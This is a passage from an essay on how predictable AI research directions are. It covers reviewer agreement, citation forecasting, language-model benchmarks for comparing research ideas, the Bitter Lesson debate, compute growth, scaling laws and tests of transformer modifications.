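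The committees agreed least about the best papers. One chose 29 papers for a talk or other special attention and the other chose 25, but only three were on both lists. About one would have been on both by chance. This matters for predicting the field's direction because a few outstanding papers influence later research much more than the average accepted paper.

Authors were no better at judging their own work. Their median estimate of a paper's chance of acceptance was about 70%, but the actual acceptance rate was about 26%. Coauthors who ranked their joint papers disagreed about which of two was better roughly a third of the time.

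The field's growth doesn't seem to have made reviewing much less consistent. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, used public ICLR scores to simulate what a second committee would have decided. Submissions to ICLR rose from 489 in 2017 to 11,663 in 2025, but the estimated disagreement rate stayed between 20% and 25%, with no clear trend. These estimates are probably a little low. When Huang tested the method on the 2021 experiment, it estimated 21.9% disagreement, but the real committees had disagreed on 26.6% of the papers that reached a decision.

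### Scores and later citations

Two committees can agree and still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that scored papers by counting their references would agree perfectly. So they also checked whether the 2014 scores had predicted how often other papers cited each paper over the next seven years. They used the logarithm of the citation count so that a few very highly cited papers wouldn't dominate the result.

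For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between score and citations was 0.051, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. With a standard error of 0.049, this is indistinguishable from zero. For 680 rejected papers that could be traced, the correlation was 0.22, which is still weak but very unlikely to be due to chance.

Part of the difference arises because the committees had already rejected nearly all the low-scoring papers, so the scores of the accepted papers varied too little to predict much. Similarly, height has a lot to do with who gets into a professional basketball league, but it is a poor guide to who is the best player in it.

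If scores and citations had a correlation of 0.30 across all submissions, both followed bell curves, and the conference accepted exactly the top quarter by score, the correlation would be about 0.15 among accepted papers and 0.22 among rejected ones. The second figure matches what Cortes and Lawrence found, but their 0.051 for accepted papers is about two standard errors below 0.15. So the narrow range of scores among accepted papers can explain much of the weak correlation, and chance or a real inability to rank good papers has to explain the rest.

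Measuring the correlation across all the papers together doesn't solve the problem. The correlation looks strong, but acceptance itself brings citations, because accepted papers come out earlier and get more publicity. The data also leave out 584 rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence couldn't find, many of which probably had low scores and few or no citations.

Reviewers in 2014 also judged whether each paper could have a major impact, which is closer to forecasting. Among accepted papers, these judgments had a correlation of 0.16 with later citations, which accounts for less than 3% of the variation. The best predictor was reviewers' confidence in their own reviews, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing explains this, since a clear paper makes its reviewers confident and is easier to build on.

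### Influential papers that reviewers rejected

The most cited of the rejected 2014 papers has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Several other influential papers also had difficulty getting accepted.

- **Word2vec.** This Google program gives each word a list of numbers, so that words used in similar ways get similar lists. It became one of the most widely used tools in language research. According to CSPaper's *From "Strong Reject" to AI Revolution*, reviewers for ICLR 2013 rated the paper "strong reject". Mikolov, Chen and colleagues (2013) presented it there only as a workshop poster. CSPaper also says that the paper won an award at NeurIPS in 2023 for its lasting influence, but the award went to a follow-up that NeurIPS had accepted later in 2013.
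- **SIFT.** David Lowe's method finds distinctive points in an image that a program can recognize in other images, and it was a leading tool in computer vision before deep learning. In a statement quoted in Proginn's *人工智能领域有哪些曾被拒稿的优秀工作?*, a collection of such stories, Lowe says that the two main vision conferences rejected early versions around 1997 and 1998. He published it after he "added more of a systems flavor".
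- **DenseNet.** In this neural network design, each layer receives the output of all the layers before it. A contributor to the same collection says that one vision conference rejected the paper because it had no results on ImageNet, and that another then named it best paper.

The reviewers who rejected DenseNet seem to have wanted a result on a large, well-known benchmark, which is what had convinced the field in 2012. That is reasonable to ask of most papers, but it makes an idea harder to publish before someone has paid for a large experiment.

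Like the famous failed forecasts, these stories can't show how often reviewers are wrong. In 2014, reviewers rejected three papers for each one they accepted, so even skilled committees would have turned down some that later succeeded. The stories also leave out good ideas whose authors gave up after a rejection, whereas in all three cases above the authors kept going and reviewers at most delayed the work.

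### Picking the better of two ideas

Citations measure popularity as well as merit. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested predictions against benchmark results instead. The task was to read descriptions of two methods for the same goal, such as two ways of getting a language model to break its safety rules, and predict which had scored higher on most of the benchmarks used to compare them. The methods and results came from published papers, with 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing.

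Twenty-five language researchers judged 45 of the pairs, in panels of five that each covered one topic. The panels' majority votes were right on 22 pairs (48.9%), about the same as random guessing. Wen and colleagues also trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 further on their 6,000 examples and combined it with a program that searched for related papers. This system was right on 29 of the 45 pairs (64.4%) and on 77% of the full test set.

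The system judged only seven more pairs correctly than the experts did. With samples this small, the experts' true accuracy could plausibly be between 35% and 63%, and the system's between 50% and 77%. The experts also spent only about nine minutes on each judgment and worked from written summaries, whereas a researcher choosing a real project can talk to colleagues and try a small experiment first.

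It is also unfair to compare the experts' 48.9% with the system's 77%, which comes from the full set of pairs. The experts judged only 45 pairs, which Wen and colleagues describe as a challenging subset. The system did worse on those 45 than on the full set, and the experts might also have done better on easier pairs.

The scoring, on the other hand, put the system at a disadvantage. The system was given each pair twice, with the order of the ideas reversed the second time, and its answer counted as wrong if it didn't choose the same idea both times. A program that guessed at random each time would therefore score 25%, whereas experts who guessed would score 50%. This also casts doubt on Wen and colleagues' remark that language models without the extra training did no better than random guessing. GPT-4.1 scored about 52%. If it had changed its answer on a fifth of the pairs, it would have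 been right on 65% of the others.

The choice of pairs could be a bigger problem. Both methods in a pair come from the same paper, and often one is the paper's own new method. Papers usually appear because the new method won, so a system could do well by recognizing which method was new. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy was about the same whether the newer or the older method had won. They also tested 289 other possible shortcuts, and accuracy held up reasonably well against 255 of them. But they left out ties, and most ideas that fail completely are never published.

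They best addressed this problem by testing the system on unpublished ideas, each compared with an existing method. The system was right on 21 of 33, or 63.6%. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 8% of the time. If most of the new ideas lost to the existing methods, always betting against the new idea might have scored as well.

### The 2026 follow-up

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built a larger set of 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards for language tasks. Each pair compared two methods on one benchmark, and the methods could come from different papers. They trained much smaller models, with eight billion parameters, and kept the rule that an answer must stay the same when the order of the pair is switched.

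| Test | Pairs | Who or what judged | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, language ideas | 45 | Panels of five experts | 48.9% |
| Wen and colleagues, language ideas | 45 | Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with paper search | 64.4% |
| Wen and colleagues, full test set | 1,585 | Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with paper search | 77.0% |
| Wen and colleagues, unpublished ideas | 33 | Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with paper search | 63.6% |
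| Mule and colleagues, main test | 869 | Small fine-tuned model | 77.1% |
| Mule and colleagues, main test | 869 | GPT-5 without extra training | 61.1% |
| Mule and colleagues, newer tasks outside language | 705 | Best of their trained models | 49.1% |
| Wen and colleagues' test set, used by Mule and colleagues | 1,750 | Best of their trained models | 67.5% |

The main test, which produced the 77.1% figure, did not really measure forecasting, because the training ideas and the test ideas came from the same years. The model could learn from a 2022 paper which kinds of method had been winning and apply this to a pair of ideas from 2020, using information that a forecaster in 2020 would not have had.

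The test on newer tasks is closer to forecasting. It used papers from 2024 onward, on subjects such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules. The best specially trained model was right on 49% of these pairs, and GPT-5 on 46%. Both figures are well above the 25% expected from independent guesses, but the advantage of the special training had nearly disappeared. Since the tasks differed from the training data in both subject and date, it is unclear which difference caused the fall.

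Mule and colleagues also examined the reasons their models gave for their choices. The model with the highest score on the newer tasks increasingly gave the reason that an idea was "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. On a leaderboard where scores rise every year, the newer method is usually better. A model that has learned this pattern is extending a trend, as a persistence forecast does, and would miss cases where an old method returns.

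### Ratings before and after the work

Most decisions about research are based on how promising an idea sounds, before there is a paper to review. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested such judgments by having 43 researchers each carry out one idea, chosen at random within their preferred topics. People had written 19 of the ideas, and a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had written 24. The researchers didn't know whether a person or the model had written their idea, and they spent an average of 103 hours running experiments and writing a short paper.

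Experts had rated the ideas from 1 to 10 before the work began, and 58 experts then rated the finished projects. The average overall rating fell from 4.60 to 3.97 for the human ideas and from 5.38 to 3.41 for the AI ideas. The AI ideas had been clearly ahead, but the human ideas finished slightly ahead, by a margin that could be due to chance in a sample of 43.

In most comparisons, the ratings of an idea before and after the work were only weakly related, which is the more important result for prediction. Among the AI ideas, the ones that had sounded most exciting tended to be less exciting once someone had tried them. Language models have improved greatly since this study, so it is a poor guide to the quality of AI ideas in 2026. But how hard human raters find it to judge an untested idea is less likely to have changed.

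Some of the weakness probably comes from the ratings themselves. If half the variation in a single score is personal opinion, as at NeurIPS in 2014, two groups of raters would disagree considerably even about identical material. The later raters could also see how large the improvements were and whether the experiments were sound, and a project can lose points on either even if the original idea wasn't bad.

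### Predicting which concepts researchers will combine

Other forecasts use the literature as a whole. *Predicting the Future of AI with AI* (Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues, 2022) collected 64,719 concepts from the titles and abstracts of 143,000 AI papers and linked any two that appeared in the same title or abstract. The task was to predict which unlinked pairs would become linked within one, three or five years. *A Method to Predict Semantic Relations on Artificial Intelligence Papers* (2022) describes a public contest in which entrants received the network of linked concepts up to 2017 and had to rank pairs by their chance of being linked by 2020.

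Krenn and colleagues scored the models by AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a model ranks a random pair that became linked above a random pair that didn't. Guessing gives 50%. The best models reached 93%, and they exceeded 99% for pairs that later appeared together in at least three papers.

Much of this success came from popular concepts such as "neural network", which keep gaining links because researchers try them on many subjects. One of the methods only added up how many links the two concepts already had, and it beat some of the machine learning models. This is useful evidence that next year's papers will resemble this year's, but it doesn't take much insight to predict that people will combine "deep learning" with one more subject.

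The test was also a little easier than real forecasting, because Krenn and colleagues drew their list of concepts from papers up to 2020. The list could therefore include terms that nobody was using in 2017. A new link only means that two terms appeared together, and Krenn and colleagues say that predicting a link does not establish whether it is important.

### Why high accuracy can mislead

A model can be right about most pairs and still be wrong nearly every time it predicts a link. Suppose 1,000 of a million unlinked pairs will become linked. A model correctly identifies 90% of those 1,000 and wrongly predicts a link for 10% of the rest. It has then predicted 100,800 links, of which 900 are correct.

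| | Become linked | Stay unlinked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model predicts a link | 900 | 99,900 | 100,800 |
| Model predicts no link | 100 | 899,100 | 899,200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The model classifies 900,000 pairs in a million correctly, so its accuracy is 90%. But only 900 of its 100,800 positive predictions come true, which is less than 1%. So many pairs stay unlinked that even a small rate of false alarms produces far more wrong predictions than there are links to find. A model that always predicted "no link" would be 99.9% accurate but would find none of the links.

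The share of positive predictions that are right depends heavily on how rare the event is. In Krenn and colleagues' data, about 1% to 3% of the pairs became linked. If the figure in the example were 2%, or 20,000 pairs, the same model would find 18,000 of them and raise 98,000 false alarms, so about 16% of its positive predictions would be right. A user can also raise this share by looking only at the pairs the model ranks highest, but would then miss most of the other pairs that become linked.

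Gu and Krenn (2024), in *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs*, tried to predict importance as well. Their models predicted which unlinked pairs of concepts from optics and quantum physics would have collected a given number of citations three years later. The AUC was above 90% in most tests. But nearly all of the pairs got no citations because nobody wrote about them, so a model could do well just by predicting which pairs someone would study.

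In a harder test, which included only pairs that researchers later linked, the model had to distinguish pairs that would get at least 100 citations from those that would get five or fewer. On later data the AUC fell to about 67%, closer to the 50% expected from guessing than to the original figure. When Gu and Krenn had their model rank all the pairs still unlinked in 2023, "renewable energy" and "cancer cell" came first. They call this combination "a very high-risk bet", and it seems to have ranked first more because both concepts are popular than because the project is promising.

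### Extending trends in the literature

Another method is to see what is growing and expect more of it. Hao's 2019 count of papers did this informally, and Eger, Li and colleagues (2019) did it more systematically. They collected about 17,000 papers on machine learning and language from June 2017 to December 2018, and compared each paper's citations with those of papers that appeared within ten days of it. One of them then sorted the top 100 papers in each subject by task and method.

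Some evidence suggests that early citations predict later ones. Eger and colleagues cite a test by the physicist Mark Newman, who picked 50 papers with unusually many citations for their age. Five years later, those papers had 15 times as many citations as papers that had started with the same number. But this method works only after publication, when other researchers have begun to cite the work.

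Eger and colleagues used the top papers to predict that, in the short and medium term, text generation would lead language research, and reinforcement learning and adversarial methods would lead machine learning. Adversarial methods include attempts to fool neural networks, as well as image generators in which one network produces pictures and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. They also guessed that research on representing the meaning of text as numbers would gradually decline.

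The forecast about text generation was right, and a good one for early 2019. Reinforcement learning lost attention within about two years and became central again only in 2024. Diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step, largely replaced adversarial image generators in the early 2020s, although attacks on AI systems remain an active subject. Text representations did lose attention, but much later than the forecast implied. BERT belonged to that category, and researchers still cited it heavily in 2021.

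Only 5% of the top language papers mentioned reinforcement learning, so Eger and colleagues left open whether the method was less suited to language. Leading language models now depend on it, so the low figure was due more to the models of 2018 than to the method itself.

An even better clue was BERT, which ranked second among the language papers, just below a description of a contest on detecting emotions. They had labeled its method "Transformer", but they grouped the language papers mainly by task, so their forecast was about generation and representation and didn't mention that design, which would soon dominate both.

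Schopf, Arabi and Matthes (2023), in *Exploring the Landscape of Natural Language Processing Research*, sorted 74,279 language-processing papers into fields and plotted each field's size against its growth between 2018 and 2022. They called large, fast-growing fields "trending stars". Language models were the clearest example, and Schopf and colleagues expected their growth to continue and probably accelerate. They also expected growth in systems that combine text with images or speech, conversational systems, and research on making language technology responsible and trustworthy.

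Most of these forecasts came true. Language models dominated the field's conferences by the end of 2023, and the leading models of 2026 take images as well as text. The forecast about responsible technology is harder to score because it didn't include a number. None of the forecasts was very risky, since ChatGPT was already famous by early 2023.

The same method would probably have missed language models a few years earlier. Schopf and colleagues note that researchers had long studied them but that the number of papers began to grow significantly only in 2018. A chart of papers from 2013 to 2017 would have shown an old subject with unremarkable growth. Extending trends works while they last, but someone choosing an approach most needs to know when a trend will begin or end.

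Schopf and colleagues also placed each field on a life cycle, in which the yearly number of papers rises and then falls along a bell curve. This can describe a subject such as syntactic parsing, which they found near the end of its cycle, but not a field that revives after a decline, as neural networks did twice.

### From single ideas to whole approaches

Even modest skill at judging individual ideas is valuable to someone who makes many choices. A laboratory that can test only one idea from each of 100 pairs would pick the better one about 64 times with Wen and colleagues' system, compared with 50 by tossing a coin. A student who chooses one approach for the next ten years can't rely on such an average, because they make only one choice.

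Many weak judgments can combine into a reliable one if their errors are independent. Suppose each of 101 small comparisons between approaches A and B has a 64% chance of favoring the one that will prove better. The majority would then be right more than 99% of the time. But if the comparisons all share one mistaken assumption, such as that computing power will stay as expensive as it is now, the majority is right only 64% of the time, the same as a single comparison.

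Shared assumptions of this kind are common because researchers compare methods using current data, hardware and benchmarks. In the digit-reading tests of 2003, for example, the methods tied on equal data, and the useful clue was that the neural network improved with more examples. None of the tests on pairs of ideas covered how the two methods would compare with a hundred times more data or computing power.

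The tests also contain thousands of ideas from a few years when deep learning was dominant. A model trained on them can learn which changes to a neural network usually help. But the tests include almost no cases in which one approach replaced another, and too few such cases have occurred since the 1950s to train a model on.

People who are poor at predicting which individual ideas will succeed may still be able to predict how a broader approach will fare. An approach can succeed even if most papers on it fail, because researchers keep what works and drop the rest. For example, a forecaster may have good reason to think that neural networks will improve without being able to say which of a hundred neural network papers will matter.

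Rarity is still a problem when predicting which approach will succeed. If there are 200 marginal research communities and one of them will take the lead, a forecaster who has a 90% chance of recognizing it, and who wrongly picks 10% of the others, would pick about 21 communities, at most one of which would be the next leader.

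## Which features of the direction have been predictable?

A forecaster who can't name the next leading approach may still know something about it, for example that it will use far more computation than today's. The best-known argument for this kind of forecast comes from the essay *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019).

### Sutton's argument

Sutton argued that general methods that use computation have outperformed methods that rely on people's knowledge of a subject in the long run, "and by a large margin". Computation gets exponentially cheaper, but most researchers plan as if they would always have today's computers. On a fixed computer, one of the few ways to improve a chess program is to build in more knowledge of chess. But in slightly more time than a typical project takes, much more computation becomes available, and a simpler program that can use it catches up.

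Suppose a program built on expert knowledge makes 15% errors and has stopped improving. A general learning program makes 40% errors, and its error rate falls by a fifth each time its computation grows tenfold. It will overtake the expert program once its computation has grown about 25,000-fold. Until then, anyone who compares them will prefer the expert program.

Sutton drew his cases from chess, Go, speech and vision. The program that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on searching huge numbers of possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same happened in Go about 20 years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a DARPA-sponsored speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems based on knowledge of words, sounds and the vocal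 tract. In vision, deep learning replaced hand-designed features such as SIFT.

He saw the same sequence each time. Researchers build their own knowledge into their systems, which helps at first and is satisfying to do. Progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from an opposing approach that scales up search or learning.

### Objections

Sutton chose the examples for his "bitter lesson" after the winners were known. Lydia Nottingham writes in a blog post that the lesson "only becomes legible in hindsight". *Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (2022) objects more bluntly that the history of AI is still too short, and that its real bitter lesson is that "We can't predict what works".

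A fair test would also count the general methods that used a lot of computation but never became dominant. Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver, from the late 1950s, could search for a solution to any problem described in the right form. The number of possibilities grew too fast for it to solve practical problems, which helped turn the field toward expert systems. Evolutionary algorithms, which improve a population of candidate solutions by variation and selection, can also use almost unlimited computation. A forecaster who accepted Sutton's argument in 1990 would still have had to choose between these algorithms, neural networks and several other general methods.

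Sutton's summary also simplifies the speech case. Carnegie Mellon's Harpy, the most successful system in the DARPA program, searched a large network of possible sentences, but people had supplied the knowledge of grammar and pronunciation in it.

A week after the essay appeared, Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that human design had only moved elsewhere. Convolutional networks are good at labeling images partly because people designed them to recognize an object wherever it appears. He argued that learning this from examples would take many orders of magnitude more computation. People also design the training procedure and label the data, so he called it "sleight of hand" to say that AI succeeds without them.

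Later results partly support both of them. By 2022, transformers led the main rankings in image classification, although they have much less built-in knowledge of how images work than convolutional networks do and needed far more training images. In reinforcement learning, *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compared components that researchers had set by hand for particular games against general ones that adapt during learning. The only hand-set component with a significant advantage was reward clipping, which limits how large a reward can be.

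Peike Li reconciles the two views in a blog post by saying that human knowledge "keeps moving upstream". People used to design the features that a vision program looked for. When programs learned to find their own features, people designed network architectures instead, and then training objectives and evaluations. If this is right, a forecaster can expect computation to take over some of the work that researchers now do by hand, and researchers' knowledge to remain useful.

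It is also unclear what counts as a general method. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, distinguishes a "hard" reading, that scale is all you need, from a "soft" one, that approaches relying on human knowledge have historically lost to approaches relying on computation. She asks whose knowledge the soft reading means. Language models need little knowledge from their designers, but they absorb a great deal from the people who wrote their training text. In Go, a program can generate any number of new games, because the rules determine who won. Rogers argues that language is different, because new facts and new ways of saying things have to keep coming from people.

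### Sutton's view of language models

Many supporters of scaling cite Sutton's essay, but Sutton isn't sure that language models are an example of its lesson. In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, the transcript of their September 2025 interview, he calls language models "clearly a way of using massive computation" but also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would make language models another case of a method that relies on human knowledge being overtaken.

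Sutton still held this view in 2026. He told an audience at MIT that "we just have to see" whether an opposing approach will replace language models, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). He also presented his own alternative, OaK, a design in which a program sets itself problems and keeps learning as it works on them. He couldn't show large examples of it because reliable continual learning doesn't exist yet. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says he has nothing against "fancy algorithms", as long as they improve with more computation.

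This forecast fits whether language models keep the lead, which would confirm the value of massive computation, or something replaces them, which would mean they relied too much on human knowledge. It therefore doesn't help anyone predict which will happen. Sutton's expectation that learning from experience will win is more specific, but he gave no date.

A weaker forecast in the essay is that leading systems will use far more computation than those of 2019. This forecast could have failed, and several people expected it to.

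### How fast computation has grown

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated how much computation it took to train 123 milestone systems. The amount doubled about every 21 months from 1952 to 2010, based on only 19 systems, and about every six months from 2010 to 2022. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training computation for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months.

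The learning program in the example would need about 26 years to get 25,000 times as much computation at the rate before 2010, but just over six at the rate since 2020. The same argument can therefore lead to dates 20 years apart, depending on how fast spending grows.

Sutton named the falling price of computation as the ultimate reason for the bitter lesson, but most of the recent growth in training computation has come from higher spending. According to Epoch AI, training costs rise 3.5-fold each year, while chip performance per dollar improves by about 49% a year. Together, these rates imply that computation grows 5.2-fold a year, close to the measured fivefold growth. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about three-quarters of that growth. If budgets stopped growing and chips kept improving at this rate, a tenfold increase in computation would take nearly six years instead of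 about 17 months.

Higher spending can't keep the largest training runs growing faster than chip production for long. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold. If a single run used 2% of the world's AI computing power today and both trends continued, it would use 64% in five years. Epoch AI expects growth in computing power at the top companies to depend more directly on total production once they hold a much larger share of it, perhaps within a few years. Maintaining the pace would then require adding computing capacity faster, although investment is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

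### Forecasts based on computing power

The roboticist Hans Moravec made one of the best-known forecasts of this kind in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He estimated how much computation the retina does and scaled this up to about 10 trillion operations a second for the whole brain. He then extended past trends to predict that a $10 million supercomputer would reach this speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

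Both dates were too late. In 2003 Virginia Tech built a machine that reached 10 trillion operations a second for about $5 million, and by 2017 a graphics card that did the same cost about $700. But in 2003 no program could use such a machine to do most of what people do. Moravec had successfully predicted the hardware, but he could infer little from it about when anyone would write the programs or what approach they would use. He also expected robots with human intelligence to be common by 2038, and that forecast is still open.

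Forecasts of training computation have done worse, even over a few years. Extending the old trend from 2010 would have predicted about a hundredfold increase by 2022, but the trend Sevilla and colleagues measured implies an increase of tens of millions of times. People spent more on computation because deep learning had begun to work, so a correct forecast would have required predicting the shift to deep learning.

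After that, some forecasters expected a slowdown too early. According to Sevilla and colleagues, Lyzhov argued in 2021 that growth had stalled, since GPT-3 had used only 1.5 times as much computation as AlphaGo Zero had three years before. In 2022, Lohn and Musser extended OpenAI's estimate of a doubling every three and a half months, and concluded that such growth was unsustainable and might already be slowing. They were right about that rate, but fivefold growth has continued for six years. Brooks also doubted in 2019 that the growth could last, partly because chips were improving more slowly.

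### Scaling laws

More computation is useful only if it improves results, and a *scaling law* describes by how much. Its usual measure is *loss*, which shows how badly a model predicts its data, so lower is better. In 2020 OpenAI researchers found that the loss *L* of a language model fell smoothly as its training computation *C* grew:

*L*(*C*) = (*C*₀ / *C*)^*α*

Here *C*₀ is a constant, and *α* determines how quickly the loss falls. Asterisk's *Moore’s law may be coming to an end* reports an 11% lower loss for ten times the computation, so *α* is about 0.05. According to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much computation as the previous model. By the formula, each increase should lower the loss by about 19%. Halving the loss would require about a million times as much computation, which fivefold annual growth would reach in nearly nine years.

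The formula leaves out the loss that no model can remove, since nobody can predict every next word. Researchers often add a constant for this. With either version, a company can train several small models, fit the curve and estimate the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it. This is probably the most precise forecasting tool in the field, but it applies to a method that already exists.

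Predictions made by extending the curve can still be wrong. The 2020 researchers recommended using most of any extra computation to train larger models, and relatively little to train on more data. In 2022 a DeepMind team found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, a result known as Chinchilla scaling. The results differed because the 2020 team had tested models that were too small, left some parameters out of the count and used an unsuitable training schedule.

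A forecaster who looks only at loss can also miss large differences in ability. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that a version of the transformer called Sigmoid Attention had only 2.4% more loss than the standard model. However, its average score on 12 downstream benchmarks was 32%, compared with the standard model's 48%.

### Comparing slopes

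Scaling laws fitted to two rival methods can show which one gains more from computation, though a law for one method can't show what will replace it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares transformers with the older LSTMs in this way. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach one level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower, better level. Extending the comparison to the largest training runs of 2017 gives a gap of about 77-fold.

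This gives "general method" a testable meaning. If a method's advantage grows with computation, it should eventually outperform the alternatives, whether or not people call it general. A small experiment in 2017 could have suggested that the transformer's lead would widen. But the result applies only to the designs tested. The test used a simple, single-layer LSTM, and newer recurrent layers do well in the mixed models of 2026.

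Gundlach and colleagues also estimated which improvements mattered most between 2012 and 2023. They could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency relative to the LSTM. Replacing LSTMs with transformers improved efficiency by a factor of 352, and switching to Chinchilla scaling improved it by a factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. The other improvements usually gained less than a factor of two each, and they overlapped, so their combined gain was smaller than the product of their separate gains.

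This is a big extrapolation, because the largest model in the study had about 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the leading models of 2023. If it holds, a forecaster who noticed the transformer could have ignored nearly every other proposed improvement and lost little accuracy.

### From training to use

Computation kept growing, but researchers changed what they used it for. From 2020 to 2024 they mainly scaled pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. They then used a growing share of computation for reinforcement learning. Starting with o1 in 2024, companies also scaled *test-time* or *inference* computation, which a model uses while answering. More of it lets the model reason at greater length or make several attempts and pick one.

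Progress sped up after the first reasoning models appeared. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into one measure of ability, the best models have since gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning. Someone who predicted only that bigger pretraining runs would keep improving models would have missed the source of much of this gain.

Sutton's 2019 essay did better here. It named search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit, and trying out many lines of reasoning is a form of search. But the essay gave no order or date, and it wasn't about language models.

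Li goes further and claims that whenever scaling one thing stalls, the field finds something else to scale. He lists pretraining, then reinforcement learning, test-time search and teams of models. The pattern is only a few years old, and the periods overlap more than they do in his list. *Is AI progress slowing down?* warned that it was too early to say that model scaling was over. It quotes Ilya Sutskever as saying that "the 2010s were the age of scaling", but a year later he dated that age from 2020 to 2025.

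A model's size alone has become a poor guide to its ability. In *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, Hooker points out that Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms the older Falcon 180B and BLOOM, which each have more than 20 times as many. The comparison overstates the case against scaling, because Llama-3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and used more computation in training than BLOOM. But it used much less than Falcon 180B, so better data and methods must explain part of its success.

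### How long ideas wait

Brooks and others have predicted that the next leading approach already exists in the literature. The table shows how long three important ideas took to be widely adopted. Each has two starting dates because the first version of an idea is rarely the one that succeeds.

| Idea | First version | Version closer to the winner | Took the lead | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1974, Werbos's thesis | 1986, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams | 2012 | 38 or 26 years |
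| Convolutional networks | 1980, Fukushima's neocognitron | 1989, LeCun's networks trained with backpropagation | 2012, in vision | 32 or 23 years |
| Attention | 2014, added to a recurrent network for translation | 2017, the transformer | About 2020, in language | 6 or 3 years |

The two long waits aren't independent, since both ended with the same contest in 2012, for much the same reasons. Sutton gives another example in his interview with Patel. He considers AlphaGo largely a scaled-up version of TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the early 1990s that learned by playing against itself. That wait was a little over 20 years.

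Attention probably spread faster because the chips, software and data it needed already existed. If so, how quickly the next idea spreads may also depend on how well it suits what is already in use. The table includes only ideas that were eventually adopted, so it can't be used to estimate the average wait for ideas in general. Most ideas are never adopted, and some that haven't been adopted yet may be later.

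The claim that the next approach already exists is nearly impossible to refute unless it is tied to a date, because almost every new method has some ancestor. In 2002, researchers had already published the approach that would lead in 2012. For language, however, the claim was false in 2010, because nobody had published the transformer or even the 2014 version of attention. It was true only in the broader sense that neural networks existed.

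A useful forecast has to narrow the search, and comparing how quickly approaches improve with computation might help. The forecaster in the earlier example narrowed 200 marginal communities to about 21, with a 90% chance of including the next leader. Suppose the forecaster then compares the remaining communities' approaches in this way. If this second check also has a 90% chance of keeping the right one and wrongly keeps a fifth of the others, about four false candidates remain, and the chance that the list includes the next leader is 81%. A funder could afford to back every community on it. Nobody has shown that such checks would be this accurate, and the second would fail for an approach that works only above a certain size.

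### Most changes to the transformer don't last

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tested more than 40 proposed changes to the transformer in one code library, on models with about 223 million parameters. Most made no meaningful difference. Those that helped usually were minor, made the model slower or larger, or had been developed in the same library.

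Narang and colleagues deliberately kept the training settings fixed, which may have been unfair to changes that need different ones. They asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new versions. Six replied, and all confirmed the versions were correct.

The test turned out to be a fairly good forecast. SwiGLU, a different function inside each layer, and RMS normalization, a simpler way of keeping signals at a steady size, both did well in it and are now standard. Mixtures of experts, which many of the largest models use, also did well. But so did some changes that were never widely adopted, such as product key memory, in which the model looks up stored values. The test couldn't include rotary position encoding, a now-standard way of representing word order, because it appeared two months later.

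In 2026, Zhao and colleagues tested 19 newer changes, most of which their inventors had reported as improvements. The team trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model with each change, using the same data and settings, and compared average scores on the 12 benchmarks. They also trained the standard model three times from different random starting points to see how much scores varied by chance.

Six of the 19 changes seemed to help, six seemed to hurt and seven made no clear difference. Some apparent successes are likely to be luck. Even if none of the changes had any effect, there would be a 62% chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% significance test. After correcting for this, Zhao and colleagues were left with two improvements, Softpick and HybridNorm. When they repeated the test with 3 billion parameters, HybridNorm's training broke down from all three starting points. Softpick survived,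 but at 1.2 billion parameters it had raised the average score by only 0.9 percentage points.

These results may understate how much some of the changes help. Zhao and colleagues trained on passages of only 1,024 tokens, so a change meant for long texts had little chance to help, and they didn't adjust the settings for each change. Even so, both tests suggest that a published improvement to the transformer will probably not work for other people, and that any gain will probably be small if it does. A forecaster can therefore expect the same of next year's proposals without reading them.

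### Will AI make neglected ideas cheaper to test?

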